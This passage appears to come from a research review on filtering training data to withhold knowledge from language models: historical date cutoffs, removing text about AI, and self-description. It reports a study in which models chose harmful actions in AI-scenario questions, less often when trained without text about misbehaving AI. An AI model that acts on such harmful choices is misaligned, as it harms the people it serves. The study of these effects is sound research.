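Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers to likely sources. TypewriterLM's answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from a report on American mineral resources, and an earlier version's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from the journal of the House of Representatives. Both publications are series that began before 1913, and the library catalogue dated later volumes to the start of the series.

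Dates are harder to establish where catalogues are less complete. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model on Chinese text composed before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, a rule that assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had little text from after 1644 but included some from the twentieth century. Liu then re-dated and cleaned the books, which removed all the late reign names that the cleaning rules fully targeted. A search for markers that the rules had not used still found at least four late books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the trained model revealed this contamination.

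*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) found similar problems in a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The word "Stalin" did not prove a late date, because it appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, and one "1989" was a misread 1289. After the audit, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection's bytes (roughly 9 to 90 megabytes out of about 23 gigabytes) remained as known or possible later text from one of its two sources.

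Text is much easier to filter by date than by whether it is about people. If catalogues, word lists and human reading can't fully enforce a date cutoff, a filter for text about people would probably miss much more.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues come closest to withholding information about a model from the model itself. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with most discussion of AI filtered out of the main and final phases of base training. They compared it with the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which they put through a new final phase on unfiltered text. Their blocklist included laboratories' names, fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and technical terms such as "transformer". It flagged 9.3% of the main training text, which they replaced by repeating retained documents.

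The two models then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in situations an AI might face. On questions based on articles and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on a textbook, the figures were 40% and 22%. This is evidence that text about AI affects a model's predictions of how an AI assistant will behave. It doesn't show whether the filtered model had less knowledge about itself, since the questions included the fact that the models were AI systems and covered only what they would do. The results also come from only one training run of each model.

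The filter is also hard to assess. Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of text about misbehaving AI, so its performance on those examples doesn't show how much it missed elsewhere. They then fine-tuned both models on the same 2.15 million conversations. Over 300,000 of these came from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, so both models had been exposed to AI assistants by the end of that stage.

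Fine-tuning data may matter more for self-description than the much larger pretraining set. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the data behind two families of small models. The phrase never appeared in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older pretraining collection, and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In a set of conversations used for fine-tuning, it appeared about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

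The models' behaviour followed a similar pattern. Of 42,500 passages written by a model trained on the Pile, only 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and all 62 were accidental. A base model from the newer family made such claims more often, but 74% of them came when Šekrst asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. After fine-tuning, the model referred to itself as an AI about twice as often as it wrote about AI in the third person.

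Even then, when asked to write a diary entry as itself, the fine-tuned model described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with activities such as jogging through a park. A model trained without text about AI might therefore confidently describe itself as a person. An evaluator who counted only refusals and admissions of ignorance would overlook this sign of missing self-knowledge.

### What a model could work out anyway

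The earlier distinction between arbitrary details and derivable facts is especially useful here because even a collection of code and mathematics contains many traces of its makers. The examples below are illustrations, not experimental results.

| Item | Possible source without text about people or AI | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A private person's birthday | None | Leakage |
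| People usually count in tens | Decimal numbers in mathematics and code | Little, because a model can infer it |
| Most people work by day and rest at weekends | Times recorded with changes to code | Little, if the times remain in the data |
| People forget things and make mistakes | Corrections, reminders and bug fixes | Little |
| The name of the model's developer | None, unless a file or prompt includes it | Leakage |
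| Roughly when the model's training data end | The latest dates and software versions in the data | Little |
| The model's exact number of parameters | None | Leakage, if the number is too unusual to guess |

Code also describes people directly. A payroll program may have fields for names, salaries, dependants and sick leave, and programmers write comments to one another in ordinary language. Removing the comments and replacing the field names with random letters would hide much of this, but the remaining structure, such as twelve monthly payments and a different rule after the age of 65, would still reveal something about the people on the payroll.

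The claim that a model "knows nothing about people" is therefore almost certainly false for any model trained on human work. A developer could more plausibly claim that a model can't name any individual, or that it predicts people's reactions no better than a stated simple rule. Each of these claims needs its own test questions and floor.

### Comparisons that remain possible

Developers can withhold one part of the subject at a time, such as texts on persuasion, accounts of how laboratories test AI, or biographies, while keeping enough ordinary prose for both models to understand the questions. The usual rules for matching twins then apply again. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models at about $35,000, so a pair of that size would cost about $70,000.

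The separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing everything. Suppose a test asks how people react to an insult, and a model can learn the answers from either novels or psychology texts. These scores are invented:

| Text removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Novels | 78% |
| Psychology texts | 77% |
| Both | 50% |

The losses from removing each kind of text alone add up to 5 points, but removing both together loses 30, because each kind can substitute for the other. Experimenters should therefore remove parts together as well as one at a time.

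Researchers can also withhold a subject in graded amounts. Liu trained three models of 294 million parameters that differed only in their training collections. One collection ended in 1644, one ended in 1840, and one also included later court records. Each model took about four hours to train on a single graphics processor. Liu measured how well the models predicted a later history of the Qing dynasty, relative to a modern model. The relative difficulty of events after 1840, compared with those up to 1820, was 1.33 for the 1840 model and 1.16 for the model with the later records.

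Those two models' predictions diverged starting in the 1820s, where the added records begin, rather than in 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of the earlier collection end in 1820 because officials did not compile the next set until 1856. The effective boundary of a model's knowledge can therefore differ from the one the developer intended, and graded comparisons help locate it.

Extrapolating from partial removal to complete removal is risky. In the experiments by Gaber and colleagues, accuracy on invented facts levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. If a common fact about people appears in 10,000 documents, removing 90% leaves 1,000, and the model's score may hardly change. Removing 99% leaves 100, and 99.9% leaves ten. A useful series would therefore cut the remaining amount tenfold at each step and focus on the smallest amounts, where scores are likely to fall fastest.

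For self-knowledge, the design that takes the least compute is to fine-tune two copies of a finished base model, one with statements about its name, developer and nature and one without. Both copies share whatever pretraining taught them about AI, so the difference between them would measure only what fine-tuning adds. Šekrst found that fine-tuned models largely reverted to their earlier behaviour without the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, so evaluators should test both copies with and without that formatting. No published experiment appears to have used this design to measure self-knowledge.

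Developers could also start with a training set that has almost no human content and add some. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world would be much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video. An experimenter could train one model in such a world and a second in the same world with a measured amount of human material added. The models' training would differ only in that material, as the definition of Δ requires. The results would apply to systems trained in generated worlds but would reveal little about a language model that first learned from the web.
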